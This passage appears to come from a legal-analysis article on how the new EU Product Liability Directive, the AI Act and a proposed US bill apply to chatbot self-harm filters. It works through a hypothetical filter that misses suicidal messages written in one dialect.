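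Countries are applying these rules somewhat differently. Finland's and Sweden's proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows that. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents, while Finland's limits orders to how the company presents existing evidence. Compiling old results does not require running a new test, so a company that never measured its errors may have little to disclose. The last presumption in the table reduces the advantage of not having measured them.

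A company cannot exclude or cap this liability by contract, and a third party's conduct does not reduce it. In the earlier example of a criminal who used a gap in a misuse filter to attack a hospital, the patient's family would still have to prove a defect and a causal link, but the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the criminal.

### Why an expensive repair is not a defence

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software still within its control, or from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, so a company that runs a filter on its own servers keeps control until it retires the filter.

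The directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates, but a company that decides not to retrain its classifier is liable for injuries the defect causes. The directive's explanatory recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, so a company could argue that the rule covers only cybersecurity updates. However, the binding article refers to safety in general, so the broader reading is better for a self-harm filter.

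The most important defence for a known error is the development risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if, while it controlled the product, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible, so it doesn't matter what the company knew. Finland's draft omits this defence, but Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries are keeping it.

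The defence requires that nobody could have discovered the defect, so being unable to repair a known defect is not enough. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applied the 1985 version to blood infected with hepatitis C. The suppliers knew that some bags carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify them. He held the suppliers liable because the defence does not cover known risks, even when they are hard to avoid. A company that knows about a classifier's error and is waiting for the budget to retrain it has a much weaker excuse than those suppliers had.

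Cost can still matter when a court decides what safety the public may expect. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a false positive in a protective system: a car's side airbags had gone off without a collision, which the driver said caused his stroke. The court held that a manufacturer must take the design measures that are objectively necessary and reasonable. Because what is reasonable can depend on expense, a company could argue that no affordable filter detects every cry for help, but it would be much harder to argue that people should expect an error to remain for months because the repair is inconvenient.

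### A filter that misses one dialect

Suppose a company launches a chatbot in Germany on 15 December 2026. In January it learns that its self-harm filter detects 90% of messages expressing suicidal intent in standard German, but only 45% in one dialect. It schedules retraining for June. In March a dialect speaker tells the chatbot that he intends to hurt himself. The filter misses the message, the chatbot continues as normal, and he seriously injures himself.

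The chatbot's launch date brings it under the new rules, the company is its manufacturer, and the directive covers the man's injury. The main dispute would be over whether the product is defective. Nobody can expect the filter to catch everything, but the 90% figure shows how much protection it gives other users, and the company could foresee that dialect speakers would use it. The company might cite the rule that a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. But that rule concerns comparisons between products, and the man's complaint is that the same product protects him half as well as it protects his neighbours.

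He would ask the court to order disclosure of the January test results. If the company refused, the court would presume a defect.

The results would also help to prove causation. The filter misses 55% of suicidal messages in the dialect, compared with 10% in standard German, so about 45 of every 55 misses in the dialect, or 82%, result from its weakness there. The man also has to show that the missed message led to his injury. The court may presume this, because self-injury is the typical result of a failed self-harm filter. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that a flag would only have displayed a helpline number that he had already dismissed several times. That would be risky, because he could reply that the chatbot's response to a flag was defective too.

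The development risk defence fails because the company found the error with an ordinary test that it could have run before launch. Sap and colleagues had reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label African Americans' tweets as offensive. Those errors were false positives rather than missed messages, but they gave developers good reason to test each dialect separately.

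The weakness existed at launch, so the company cannot argue that it arose later. If the filter had worked at launch and then deteriorated because young people adopted new slang, the company would still be liable, since it controlled the filter and had not updated it. The retraining planned for June does not affect either defence.

Finally, the company could argue that the man caused his own injury. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, and national law decides what counts as fault. But this argument seems weak when the product has a safeguard designed for people in his condition.

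Under the directive, the company would be equally liable to someone injured in December, before it knew of the error. Not knowing about an error therefore gives a company little protection, so it has less reason to avoid testing. The fact that the company discovered the error in January matters more to a separate negligence claim, which the directive leaves to national law.

### Changing the facts

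If the company had announced the weakness on its website in February, it would probably still be liable, because under the directive a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A crisis number shown throughout every conversation in the dialect would be more useful, because it would replace some of the missing protection.

Temporary human review could change the result. If trained reviewers caught three-quarters of the dialect messages that the filter misses, detection would rise from 45% to about 86%, close to the rate in standard German, and a court might find the chatbot was no longer defective in March. The company would have to persuade the court to treat the review as part of the product, since the directive does not cover services on their own. If a reviewer saw the man's message and ignored it, the man could also sue for negligence.

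If the company had released the chatbot in 2025 and updated it in February 2027, the old rules would apply instead of the stricter new ones, unless the update was a "substantial modification", which the directive treats as a new product. Unless other safety rules set their own test, an update qualifies only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. A new companion mode that encouraged long emotional conversations might qualify. Retraining that only improved detection would not, but retraining that made the filter worse in another language might.

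Finally, suppose the filter instead flags harmless text. A translator pastes a novel's suicide scene into the chatbot, the filter locks her account for a week, and she loses €3,000 of work. She gets nothing under the directive, because a purely financial loss does not count as damage. If the lock had caused a medically recognised illness that kept her from working, she could have claimed the same €3,000.

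### The harms left out

The directive also does not allow claims based only on discrimination or invasion of privacy. If the dialect is spoken mainly by one ethnic group, its speakers might have a claim under equality law, and data protection law provides a separate right to compensation. A blocked customer might sue for breach of contract. The directive leaves these claims available, but its rules on evidence do not apply to them.

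Most of the wrongly flagged people in the cases described above would get little from the directive, because their losses were mainly financial or reputational. The directive's list of covered damage also omits loss of liberty, such as a wrongful arrest.

Under the directive, a company that runs a self-harm filter may have to pay for a serious injury when the filter misses a message, but it usually pays nothing when the filter blocks a harmless one. The cheapest response to the dialect error may therefore be to lower the threshold for everyone who uses the dialect. This would protect some people in danger, but it would also flag many more who are not, which matters most if a flag closes an account or sends the police to somebody's home.

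### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped some of these people by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. It covered fault-based claims for any harm that national law compensates, which could include discrimination. But it would not have made purely financial loss recoverable where national law did not already allow it, so the translator might have gained nothing.

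The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for the proposal's return and the centre-right opposed them.

### Corrective action under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not itself compensate victims, but it comes closer to requiring a repair. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately take the necessary action to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate and inform the authorities. A provider that knew of a serious error in January and did nothing before June would have trouble complying, though an interim measure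 might be enough if it brought the system up to the Act's standards.

These duties have not yet started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from The National Law Review, explains that an amendment in force since July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and police face matching, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

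A chatbot's self-harm filter is not on the list, so Article 20 would probably not apply unless the filter counted as part of a medical device. The Act's credit-scoring category also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, which would leave out most banks' fraud filters.

The delay also affects compensation, because a court must presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the damage, and a product cannot break the high-risk rules until they apply. Until then, claimants will have to rely on the other presumptions or on safety rules already in force, such as the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities. That duty would not help the dialect speaker, because nobody attacked the filter.

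### The American proposal

In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, let injured people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and stop companies from waiving those rights by contract. It would remove much of the doubt about whether a chatbot is a product for families such as the Raines, who are suing OpenAI over their son's suicide.

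The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Durbin is leaving the Senate then, so another senator would have to join Hawley in reviving it.

### Objections over cost and innovation

DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement by the German chambers of industry and commerce, raised concerns about the procedural fairness of Germany's rules on disclosing evidence. A claimant could use a weak case to search a company's files, and collecting test records is expensive even for a company that eventually wins. The directive partly addresses these problems by requiring a plausible claim first, limiting disclosure orders to what is proportionate, and letting defendants seek evidence from claimants too.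 How well these safeguards work will depend on the judges, especially in countries where courts rarely order much disclosure.

Small companies have more reason to worry about the cost. Januschewsky, an Austrian who builds his own software, argues that the new liability matters more to small developers than the AI Act does. They will be liable even if they were careful, and they cannot limit that liability by contract. The directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small company whose software it uses as a component. The injured person can still claim against the small company, so it may still need insurance.

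The broader objection is that liability discourages innovation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, said in the October debate that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who wants AI firms to be liable, argued in the same debate that when a phone charger explodes, people hold its maker liable and do not praise it as innovative.

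Her comparison works best for obvious failures. A charger that explodes has no benefit to set against the injury, whereas a filter that misses half the messages in one dialect still catches the other half. A small company that sells such a filter to schools might withdraw it rather than insure it, and some children would lose protection. A large chatbot company has less reason to remove its filter, because a chatbot without one would probably be defective too. Kokalari's argument is also incomplete, because the AI Act does not compensate injured people, and she led Parliament's work on the package that delayed its high-risk rules.
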